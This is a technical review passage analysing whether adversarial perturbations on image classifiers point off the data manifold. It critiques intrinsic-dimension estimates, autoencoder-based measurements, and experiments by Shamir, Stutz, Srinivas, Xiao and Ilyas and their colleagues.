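In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove that the score points toward the manifold as the noise shrinks. To estimate the manifold's dimension k, an experimenter adds slight noise to an image many times, collects the scores at the noisy copies and counts their independent directions. These directions lead off the manifold, so there are n − k of them, where n is the dimension of the surrounding space. For a horizontal flat sheet in a cube, every score points up or down, so there is one independent direction and k = 3 − 1 = 2.

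The count is rarely that clear on real images. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a smoothed count because training diffusion models can be unstable, and tests it on spheres of known dimension before applying it to images.

A model can learn the manifold's shape more easily than the density along it. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) proves that, at low noise levels σ, the manifold's shape affects the score at a scale of 1/σ² (10,000 when σ = 0.01), while the effect of the density doesn't grow as σ shrinks. A model with substantial errors in its scores can therefore still locate the manifold, even if its densities are badly wrong. This favours scores over likelihoods for measuring distance from the manifold.

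The noise level is a compromise. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) explains that the score is undefined if the data lie exactly on a manifold and no noise is added. In its experiments, the training loss on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. Too much noise, however, blurs important detail. On CIFAR-10, noise about as long as a perturbation of length 0.5 has σ ≈ 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels per value. A denoiser may also be less accurate on adversarial perturbations, because it learns from random noise and they aren't random.

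### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance of the data is spread over directions. An experimenter computes the covariance matrix of the images and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are the variances along n perpendicular directions. Salvatore and colleagues define the dimension as

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. The data vary in three directions, but their effective dimension is 2 because one direction has most of the variance. If all three variances were equal, the ratio would be 3.

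The participation ratio can be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. It ignores curvature, so points spread evenly around a circle get a ratio of 2 because they have equal variance in two directions, even though one number is enough to locate a point on the circle. A flat sheet is two-dimensional, but one with variances of 9 and 1 gets a ratio of only 1.22.

The two-nearest-neighbour method uses distances instead. For each image, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of a small ball on a k-dimensional manifold grows as its radius to the power k. If the data are locally even, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so r₂/r₁ exceeds a number t with probability t⁻ᵏ. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is then 1/k, and for N images the estimate is

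k̂ = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

When k is 20, the average logarithm is only 0.05, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 5 per cent farther away than the first. Small departures from the assumptions can therefore change the estimate a lot.

Local intrinsic dimensionality gives each image its own value. In theory, it is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability inside a ball around x rises with the logarithm of its radius, as the ball shrinks to nothing. In practice, one takes m neighbours at distances T₁, …, T_m and computes

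k̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ ln(T_m/T_j) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs from j = 1 to m − 1. With m = 2, this uses the same two distances as the previous method. To get one figure for a whole dataset, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, average the quantities in the square brackets and then take the reciprocal. Two images with local values of 10 and 30 give 15 this way, not 20.

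In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are too far away to count as local. If 5,000 images filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, a smaller ball at its centre would need about 71 per cent of the larger ball's radius to contain five of them. Salvatore and colleagues note that the two-nearest-neighbour method underestimates the intrinsic dimension k unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k, so they treat its results as lower bounds.

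### How far the estimates disagree

Pope and colleagues applied the local formula to whole datasets, using 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, and tried three other methods on the smaller images. GeoMLE is designed to correct the local formula for curvature and uneven density. The graph method measures distances along chains of neighbouring images and compares them with distances on spheres of known dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites much higher figures for MNIST from a score-based method and says the older approach severely underestimates the dimension.

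| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local formula, whole dataset (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| GeoMLE (Pope and colleagues) | 25 | 96 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours, whole dataset (Pope and colleagues) | 15 | 11 | – |
| Graph distances (Pope and colleagues) | 7 | 7 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours, single classes (Salvatore and colleagues) | – | about 20 | – |
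| Participation ratio, single classes (Salvatore and colleagues) | – | about 10 | about 20 |
| Diffusion scores, single digits (*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*) | 66 for 1s, 152 for 9s | – | – |

For CIFAR-10, estimates of the manifold's dimension k range from 7 to 96. All are far below the input dimension n of 3,072, so the codimension is large in every case. But k also sets the random-subspace baseline, which is the share k/n of a random perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold. This baseline is 0.2 per cent for k = 7 and 3.1 per cent for k = 96, a fourteenfold difference.

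Pope and colleagues tested the local formula on images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They held most of its 128 inputs at zero and varied the rest at random, so the number of free inputs was an upper limit on k. With 10,000 images of basenji dogs, the estimates ranged from 6.1 to 12.0 for 8 free inputs and from 16.0 to 27.9 for 32, depending on the number of neighbours. With more free inputs the estimates levelled off, and with four neighbours both 64 and 128 free inputs gave 26.0. This may partly reflect levelling in k itself, since some inputs might have little effect on the images, but the test gives no reason to trust the formula for k above about 30.

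The formula did better on FONTS, where k is 6, giving between 6.1 and 9.4 for the fully transformed letters. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added in 2,560 directions, it gave only 136 to 197. Pope and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to too few samples. In their tests on the basenji pictures with 10 free inputs, GeoMLE and the two-nearest-neighbour method gave estimates that were far too high, while the graph method's estimate was far too low.

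Dimension estimates with a consistent bias could still be compared with each other, but Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give evidence against assuming the bias is consistent. Each layer of most networks can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor, and they prove that such a map can't increase the dimension of the data. Yet the standard estimates typically rise over a network's early layers, even within a single ImageNet class, so at least some of the rise must come from something other than dimension. Their argument concerns networks' internal representations of images, but it also makes small differences between estimates for raw images hard to interpret.

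### Is the error smaller than the perturbation?

A method for measuring distance from the manifold should first be accurate on data whose manifold is known. One could train an autoencoder on FONTS images without giving it the program that draws them, move some images known distances off the manifold, and check whether the method recovers those distances. The method's error should be well below the length of the perturbations under study.

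Shamir and colleagues' autoencoders don't meet this standard for distances. The table compares the autoencoders' average reconstruction distance on test images with the L2 limit of the basic attack. That attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its perturbations are often smaller than the limit.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Average reconstruction distance | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.76 |
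| Attack limit | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Distance divided by limit | 1.05 | 15.8 | 19.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction error is almost 16 times the longest allowed perturbation. If a perturbation of 0.5 is perpendicular to that error and the reconstruction stays the same, the measured distance rises only from 7.88 to 7.90. This distance varies far more than that among natural images, so it can't show whether the attack has left the manifold.

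The reported figures are also inconsistent. Shamir and colleagues give mean squared errors of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0001 for the three datasets. If these are averages per pixel value, the average distances can be at most about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, 10 to 14 times smaller than the reported distances. An extra division by the number of images in a batch would explain the gap, but that is a guess. Even if the smaller distances are correct, the error is below the attack limit only on MNIST.

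An estimate of the manifold can be far off in position and still have the right directions. Suppose the data consist of a striped pattern that can slide sideways, so that k = 1. If an autoencoder makes every picture slightly too bright, its surface is in the wrong place but runs in the right direction, because sliding the pattern still changes the pixels in the same way. The autoencoder would split a perturbation into its two parts correctly but give the wrong distance.

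Blur has the opposite effect. Suppose the pattern is sin t + 0.3 sin 10t, a broad wave with fine stripes on top, and the autoencoder keeps only the broad wave. The reconstruction error is 29 per cent of the pattern's length. But a small slide changes the true pattern in proportion to cos t + 3 cos 10t, which is mostly due to the fine stripes. The autoencoder gives the direction cos t, which is 72 degrees from the true one. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, so their tangent planes could be much less accurate than their reconstructions look.

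Errors in the estimated directions also affect the comparison with random perturbations. With k = 128 and n = 3,072, a random perturbation has 4.2 per cent of its squared length along the manifold. If a perturbation is perpendicular to the true manifold but one estimated direction tilts 12 degrees toward the perturbation, the measured share is 4.3 per cent. The perturbation would then appear to point off the manifold no more than a random one does. A code with more values than the manifold has dimensions also adds spurious directions. The ImageNet code has 3,584 values, whereas the highest estimate of ImageNet's dimension by Pope and colleagues is 43. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may overestimate k.

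Better autoencoders would improve these distance estimates only up to a point. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels moves an image by about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on ImageNet, and almost all of that movement is off any low-dimensional manifold. Sensor noise adds more. Distances to the manifold smaller than these therefore mean little for real photographs.

### Do images form a single manifold?

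All these methods assume that a data manifold exists, and the evidence for low-dimensional structure in images is strong. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites the finding that 3 × 3 pixel patches from natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. Pope and colleagues found that networks needed more training images to learn to classify BigGAN pictures when more of BigGAN's inputs were allowed to vary, but enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions were also mostly harder to learn.

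None of this establishes that whole images form one smooth surface, because a dimension estimator returns a number for any set of points, even one that isn't a manifold. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* describes another possibility, in which nearby pixels depend on each other but distant ones can be independent. Then each new region of an image could add its own variation, and k would keep growing with the size of the scene.

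Brown and colleagues argue that image data form a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. They reasoned that if the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better than one generator using the same total computation. They measured image quality by FID score, where lower is better. Splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10, while splitting the images at random made it worse on both. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split scored slightly better than the split by class, but the uncertainties were large. On CIFAR-100 the split by class did much worse, which they attribute to having too few images per class.

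The improvements are consistent with separate manifolds, but they could also occur if thin bridges connect the classes, because images of one class are more alike and so easier to model. Brown and colleagues also found that the estimated dimension varied between classes on every dataset except SVHN, but noise can produce such differences too. *3L-D* (2026) found that noise explained the differences between light levels in a low-light image dataset, and found no evidence of separate manifolds there.

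Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that the dimension varies even within a class. In one of their examples, two numbers determine the positions and sizes of a rectangle and a disk. When one shape hides the other or lies outside the frame, only one of the numbers affects the picture. About 27 per cent of the images fell close to one-dimensional curves, and the rest spread over two-dimensional sheets. In photographs, a beard adds ways for a face to vary, while a school bus loses most of its ways to vary when it is so distant that it shrinks to a few yellow pixels.

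To test real images, they take the quantity in square brackets in the local formula, call it q(x), and compute

I = (m − 1) · variance of q / (mean of q)²

On a smoothly sampled manifold, q is an average of m − 1 independent values, each with mean 1/k and variance 1/k², so the value of I should be close to 1 for any k. With 100 neighbours, it was close to 1 for points on artificial ellipsoids and 17.25 for the rectangles and disks. It was well above 1 for every class tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three other datasets.

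Wang and Wang conclude that images lie on pieces of different dimensions glued together along their edges, a structure known as a CW complex. The test rejects a smoothly sampled manifold, but uneven sampling could also raise I. With 5,000 images per class, an image's 100 nearest neighbours aren't all very close to it. In the 20-dimensional ball described earlier, they would extend across 82 per cent of the radius. Guth and colleagues, using a different method, also found that the dimension around an image varies substantially with its content, which they contrast with the usual assumption of a low-dimensional manifold.

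If the manifold's pieces differ in dimension, the distance from an input to the nearest piece is still well defined, but no single tangent plane fits where pieces of different dimension meet. A fixed code length would also assign too many on-manifold directions to simple images and too few to complicated ones, so the share of a random perturbation expected to lie along the manifold would have to be calculated separately for each image.

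## Do perturbations on natural images point away from the manifold?

The direction claim is that adversarial perturbations point away from the data manifold more than random directions do. Shamir and colleagues tested this on natural images using tangent planes from autoencoders, but the autoencoders' errors can be much larger than the perturbations. The autoencoders covered only planes and cars for CIFAR-10 and only goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet, so on those datasets they attacked only images from these classes.

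### How much of a perturbation lies along the manifold

They ran PGD with an L2 limit on correctly classified test images, split each perturbation δ into its two parts and computed

R = ‖δ‖ / ‖δ∥‖

where δ∥ is the part along the estimated tangent plane. R is 1 if the perturbation lies in the plane, and it grows without limit as the perturbation becomes perpendicular to it. For a random direction, R is about √(n/k).

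They also measured how much of the attack's effect comes from δ∥. The full perturbation raises the wrong class's score relative to the original class's score, and adding only δ∥ raises it by less. The relative effect is the increase from δ∥ alone divided by the increase from the full perturbation.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
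| Estimated manifold dimension k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| R, adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| R, random directions | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Relative effect of the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Shamir and colleagues say that a network prefers off-manifold directions if R is higher for its adversarial perturbations than for random directions. Only CIFAR-10 meets this criterion. About 3.2 per cent of a CIFAR-10 perturbation's squared length lies along the estimated manifold, compared with 4.2 per cent for a random direction. On ImageNet and MNIST, perturbations point away from the estimated manifold less than random directions do. The share along the manifold is 3.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 2.4 per cent for a random direction, and 7.4 per cent on MNIST, compared with 2.0 per cent.

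Shamir and colleagues still call the perturbations roughly perpendicular to the manifold, because any R above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees. The angles are large, at about 74, 80 and 80 degrees, but a random direction makes angles of about 82, 78 and 81 degrees with the same planes. Their explanation of the MNIST result, that a linear classifier can handle the digits, would hardly apply to ImageNet.

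The small relative effects mostly repeat the measurement of R rather than providing separate evidence. If the network is nearly linear close to the image, the most efficient L2 perturbation points along the gradient. The on-manifold part then produces a share of the effect equal to its share of the squared length, which is 1/R². That gives 7.4, 3.2 and 3.3 per cent, close to the measured 8, 4 and 2 per cent. The same number of random directions would give 2.0, 4.2 and 2.4 per cent, so MNIST is the only dataset where the on-manifold part has much more effect than expected by chance.

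The on-manifold parts of the perturbations look different from the rest. Shamir and colleagues stretched their contrast to make them visible and found changes that a person might make. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When it turned a plane into a ship, the on-manifold part colored the grass blue, like the sea. Projection onto an autoencoder's plane would make almost any perturbation look somewhat like a picture, but it wouldn't by itself produce features of the target class. The examples therefore suggest that these networks also respond to meaningful patterns along the manifold.

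### Attacks confined to the manifold

In a second experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected the gradient before each PGD step, either onto the tangent plane (the on-manifold attack) or onto the directions perpendicular to it (the off-manifold attack). On average, the on-manifold attack had to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack to succeed, while the off-manifold attack had to go only 1 to 3 per cent farther.

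This result may be weaker evidence than it looks that the fragility lies off the manifold, because the on-manifold attack also had far fewer directions to choose from. That would weaken an attack whichever directions they were. Shamir and colleagues give the random baseline for R but not for these distances, though calculating it takes only a few lines.

Let m be the lead of the correct class over the wrong one, and g the gradient of that lead. If the network is locally linear, a step δ changes the lead by g · δ. The shortest step that cancels the lead therefore runs against the gradient and has length m/‖g‖. An attacker confined to a subspace S can use only the part of the gradient within it, g_S, and needs a length of m/‖g_S‖. For k random directions, ‖g_S‖² is on average (k/n)‖g‖², so the restriction multiplies the distance by about

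√(n/k)

If the attacker can use every direction except k random ones, the remaining share of the squared gradient is 1 − k/n, and the factor is

1/√(1 − k/n)

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that the first factor holds with high probability for classifiers with flat boundaries. For example, a perturbation confined to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions must be about ten times as long to change the classification, which they say may still be imperceptible.

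The table gives all distances as percentages of the unrestricted attack's distance. It compares the measured distances with two calculated values, the random-subspace baseline and a prediction from the R values in the first experiment. The prediction assumes a locally linear network, for which the distance would be multiplied by R in the on-manifold attack and by 1/√(1 − 1/R²) in the off-manifold attack.

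| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold attack, measured | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| k random directions, calculated | 700% | 490% | 648% |
| On-manifold attack, calculated from R | 368% | 559% | 550% |
| Off-manifold attack, measured | 103% | 101% | 102% |
| All but k random directions, calculated | 101% | 102% | 101% |
| Off-manifold attack, calculated from R | 104% | 102% | 102% |

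On MNIST, 16 random directions should hamper an attacker almost twice as much as the 16 manifold directions did. On ImageNet the manifold directions were also slightly more useful to the attacker than random ones, but on CIFAR-10 they were less useful. The off-manifold results are within about two percentage points of the baseline on every dataset. The values calculated from R are close to the measurements, so the two experiments largely measure the same property of the gradient and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

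The CIFAR-10 figure of 623 per cent may be too high. Both attacks stopped at the first step that changed the label. According to the stated settings, the on-manifold attack took steps of 1.2, while the unrestricted attack took steps of 0.12. The average on-manifold distance was 1.87, so overshoot could account for much of it. If both attacks overshot by half a step on average, the true figure would be about 530 per cent. The R value for CIFAR-10 is more reliable because it comes from an attack with steps of 0.04.

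The on-manifold perturbations were also small in absolute terms. The CIFAR-10 average of 1.87 is only slightly more than the L2 length of 1.74 that the usual L∞ limit allows. On ImageNet, the on-manifold attack needed an L2 length of 0.849, which is about half a brightness level per value when spread evenly, too small a change for anyone to see. If the ImageNet tangent planes were accurate, this would be strong evidence against the claim that keeping an input on the manifold removes the errors.

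But they probably include many directions that lead off the true manifold. If k is 43, the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet, the baseline rises from 6.5 to about 59 times the unrestricted distance, or a length of about 8.8. The protection the true manifold would give therefore depends heavily on k, which nobody knows.

### Why equal sensitivity still matters

Given the random-subspace baseline, the measurements are no longer evidence of a preference, but they are still interesting. Natural images vary mostly along the manifold, so a network has to respond to some of those directions to tell the classes apart. It doesn't need to respond to directions in which the data never vary, and an ideal classifier might not respond to them at all, which would give an R of 1.

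The measured networks are far from that ideal. Based on the values of R, the output responds about 0.5 times as strongly to a typical off-manifold direction as to a typical on-manifold one on MNIST, 0.85 times as strongly on ImageNet and 1.15 times as strongly on CIFAR-10. Off-manifold directions outnumber on-manifold ones by between 23 and 48 to 1, so they dominate the attack even when the output is no more sensitive to them. If the output did not respond to them at all and the network were otherwise unchanged, an attacker would need perturbations about four to six times as long.

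Leftover weights would produce this pattern. In the linear example, which had the same n and k as the MNIST measurement, 12 per cent of the perturbation's squared length was on-manifold. The measured MNIST share of 7.4 per cent is of the same order, although the linear example's starting weights were chosen arbitrarily. The dimpled manifold model predicts a stronger pattern than leftover weights alone would produce, because under that model networks develop especially steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. Only the CIFAR-10 result supports this prediction, and only slightly.

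In June 2021, the month the model appeared, Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with it in a video and proposed an alternative he called the "stretchy feature model". He also published replication code. His alternative has not been tested with the kind of measurements that Shamir and colleagues made for their model.

### Handwriting, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues found that, for handwritten characters from EMNIST, the distance from an adversarial example to the plane through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours was almost equal to the length of the perturbation. They conclude that the perturbation leaves the manifold almost at a right angle. For clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, adversarial examples were also clearly farther from the estimated manifold than unaltered test images.

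Random noise would give much the same distances on EMNIST, since removing its part along 50 of the 784 directions leaves about 97 per cent of its length. Some EMNIST background pixels never change from one character to another, so an adversarial example that alters them can't be a natural EMNIST image and must lie off the manifold. The same is true of random noise, but this evidence for the location claim doesn't depend on how well an estimated plane approximates the manifold.

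Stutz and colleagues also argue from theory that perturbations should be perpendicular to the manifold. A well-trained network has a loss near zero on all natural images. If the loss were constant along the manifold, its gradient would be perpendicular to the manifold. PGD follows this gradient, so the attack would leave the manifold at a right angle.

The argument is correct if the loss is exactly constant, but it doesn't hold even approximately if the loss is only close to zero. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by a number that approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. The loss then becomes almost flat in every direction, including those off the manifold, but the direction of its gradient doesn't change. The score could therefore rise steeply along the manifold while the loss barely changes. This may be why perturbations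 on MNIST can have a sizeable on-manifold part although the network classifies 98 per cent of the digits correctly.

Stutz and colleagues made on-manifold attacks on these datasets by changing the latent variables of their class-specific generators. The attacks succeeded, though they were harder than ordinary ones. They changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. With more training images, test error and the success rate of these attacks fell together, as they had on FONTS. The link was clear on EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary attacks hardly became less successful as test error fell, which again suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes.

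Faults in the generators limit what we can conclude from the weaker result. Stutz and colleagues attribute it to generated clothes that weren't close enough to real mistakes. They also trained classifiers on the on-manifold adversarial examples, which lowered test error considerably on EMNIST but much less on Fashion-MNIST. The benefit on Fashion-MNIST returned when they replaced the generator with simple shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which don't require a learned manifold. On CelebA, a set of face photographs they sorted into male and female, most of the on-manifold examples didn't look realistic.

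### Comparing noise of equal length

One way to avoid the problem of unequal numbers of directions is to add random noise of the same length along the manifold and away from it, and compare how much each changes the output. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, did this with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. They drew a random vector, projected it either onto a 128-dimensional tangent plane from an autoencoder or onto the perpendicular directions, and measured the change in the network's class probabilities.

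For short noise, this comparison already accounts for the random-subspace baseline. Noise of length 1 along the manifold changes a locally linear output by an average squared amount of ‖g∥‖²/k, where g∥ is the on-manifold part of the gradient. Off-manifold noise of the same length changes it by ‖g⊥‖²/(n − k), where g⊥ is the off-manifold part. The two amounts are equal exactly when the on-manifold share of the squared gradient is k/n, which is the average share for a random direction. If off-manifold noise changes the output more, the gradient points away from the manifold more than a random direction would on average.

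Networks with little or no robust training reacted more to the off-manifold noise. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result for a different network and autoencoder, and it is the best support for the direction claim on natural images. But both teams used 128-dimensional autoencoders, which tend to lose fine detail. The on-manifold noise could therefore be smoother than the off-manifold noise, and the networks might react more to fine detail than to smooth changes. Comparing the manifold directions with equally smooth random directions would distinguish the two explanations.

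Srinivas and colleagues then trained networks with increasing amounts of robustness, using three methods: adversarial training, training on noisy images, and a penalty on the length of the gradient. The results followed the same course each time:

1. At first, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant.
2. The off-manifold sensitivity eventually dropped below the on-manifold sensitivity.
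3. With still stronger robust training, the on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

None of the three methods distinguishes between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that training also has to fit the labels. A penalty on the gradient's squared length is the sum of penalties on its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Only reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart, so the off-manifold part shrinks first. They argue for this explanation but do not prove it. For linear models, it is the familiar effect of weight decay, which removes weights that aren't needed to fit the labels.

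Shamir and colleagues had predicted the same pattern, since deeper dimples increase the off-manifold distance to the boundary but hardly change the on-manifold distance. The experiment matches that prediction, but boundary tilting and leftover weights predict the pattern too, so the result supports the manifold accounts as a group without favouring any one of them. Lower sensitivity to random off-manifold noise does not necessarily make a network resistant to attack. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, the networks did not become significantly less vulnerable.

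The same paper includes a theorem about gradients. Suppose we add very small random noise to an input and split the noise into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. According to the theorem, the share of the average squared change in the output that the off-manifold part would cause alone equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. For example, if the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the manifold is horizontal, both shares are 0.64.

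This measure differs from the one in the experiments because the off-manifold part of ordinary noise is much longer than the on-manifold part. When a CIFAR-10 network reacts equally to on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length, about 96 per cent of its squared gradient is off-manifold. That share would fall to half only if the network reacted 4.8 times as strongly to the on-manifold noise as to the off-manifold noise. A network can therefore be more robust off the manifold than on it in the experiments, even though most of its gradient points off the manifold.

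Srinivas and colleagues use the theorem to explain why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful to people. They compared the gradients with scores from a diffusion model, using a standard measure of visual similarity. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose as robust training got stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. This fits the three stages above.

They also argue that the data manifold is too broad a reference for a classifier. The background of a bird photograph can vary naturally without changing the label, so even an ideal classifier would ignore some on-manifold directions. In one experiment, they placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. A low on-manifold share could therefore partly reflect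 natural variation that is irrelevant to the task, which the random-subspace baseline doesn't account for.

### Attacks that seem to favour the manifold

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They use two methods, each with its own definition of "on-manifold".

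The first method runs PGD on the latent variables of a learned generator. It limits how much those variables can change, so the decoded image can still be far from the original in pixel space. Xiao and colleagues chose the limits by checking the quality of the generated images, and compared the attack with ordinary PGD on pixels. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
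|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | On latent attacks | 0.03% | 27.53% |

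Among the ordinary networks, the latent attack was more successful only on CIFAR-10, and only by two percentage points. The large differences occur in networks trained against one of the two attacks, and those networks always did better against that attack. This is good evidence that the two vulnerabilities are separate, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues. It doesn't show which is greater, because a latent change of 0.1 and a pixel change of 8/255 have no common scale. The generator's reconstruction errors may also cause some of the mistakes, and the results don't include accuracy on images that were encoded and decoded without an attack.

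The second method is a fairer comparison. For each CIFAR-10 class, Xiao and colleagues ordered perpendicular directions by how much the images vary along them. They treated the directions with the most variance as on-manifold and those with the least as off-manifold. L2 attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.14 per cent to 12 per cent when confined to the top 500 directions, 22 per cent when confined to the bottom 500, and 5.27 per cent when unrestricted.

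Both restricted attacks used the same number of directions and the same units, so they share a random-subspace baseline. High-variance directions were more useful to the attacker, which counts against any account in which networks are most fragile where the data vary least. But the bottom 500 directions were also surprisingly effective, given how little the images vary along them. A network could have ignored these directions without losing any accuracy.

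This result doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Shamir and colleagues or Srinivas and colleagues, because those studies used different directions. An autoencoder gives 128 directions that change from image to image, while the top 500 directions by variance are the same for a whole class. If the data lay on a circle, a step straight outward would leave the circle but still count as on-manifold by variance. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance, so the top 500 probably include many that lead off any thin curved manifold.

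The comparison also leaves out the 2,072 directions between the top and bottom 500. A network could be most sensitive there, and the comparison would then underestimate how much vulnerability lies outside the high-variance directions. Dividing all 3,072 directions into equal groups and attacking each group would show where sensitivity peaks.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, using 1,000 directions from either the high-variance or the low-variance end. They report accuracy of 58.74 per cent under the low-variance attack and 66.43 per cent under the high-variance attack, but conclude that the high-variance attack was stronger, so the labels are probably swapped. If their conclusion is right, it fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robust training protects mainly against off-manifold changes.

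### Does the boundary move toward the images?

To support the training claim on photographs, Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to a ResNet50 network's decision boundary. This distance fell early in training and then levelled off. They acknowledge that it was already quite small before training, unlike in their two- and three-dimensional examples.

A rough calculation shows why. If the initial boundary were a randomly oriented flat surface through the origin, its typical distance from an image x would be ‖x‖/√n, the root-mean-square pixel value. For photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, this is about 0.5, whatever the number of pixels. That distance is large in a square or a cube with sides of length 1, but the corresponding cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of 55, so the boundary starts out close to every image. A real network's initial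 boundary isn't flat, but the calculation suggests that a small distance needs no special process to explain it.

The curve also doesn't show the angle at which the boundary meets the manifold, but measuring R after each epoch could test this. If the boundary clings to the manifold, the gradient should turn away from the manifold in the early epochs, and R should rise well above the random value, √(n/k). Such a rise looks unlikely, because in Shamir and colleagues' other experiments R ended only 14 per cent above the random value on CIFAR-10 and below it on MNIST and ImageNet.

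## Training on perturbations: do they carry information about the class?

A perturbation can be almost perpendicular to the data manifold and still contain a pattern specific to its target class. In perturbation-to-class experiments, researchers check for such a pattern by training a new network on perturbed images and testing it on ordinary ones.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". It has five steps:

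1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random version, the target is drawn at random from all the classes. In the fixed version, it is always the next class on the list, so every dog gets the target "frog" and every frog gets "horse".
3. Use PGD to push each image toward its target class, according to the original network. The L2 limit is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, so a person sees hardly any change.
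4. Label each altered image with its target class. Nearly all the labels now look wrong to a person.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

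Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, the new network was never trained on a dog image labelled "dog", yet it correctly classified many of the dogs in the test set. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are kinds of dog, so the accuracy depends heavily on the dog class.

Fixed targets make a harder test than random ones, because the shape of the visible object then predicts the assigned label perfectly. With random targets, the object is unrelated to the label, so the new network gains nothing by learning shapes. A network that learned only shapes from the fixed-target set would fit the training data but classify every unmodified dog as a frog. To check for this on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network against both the true and the shifted labels. It gave the true label 43.7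 per cent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 per cent, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the objects.

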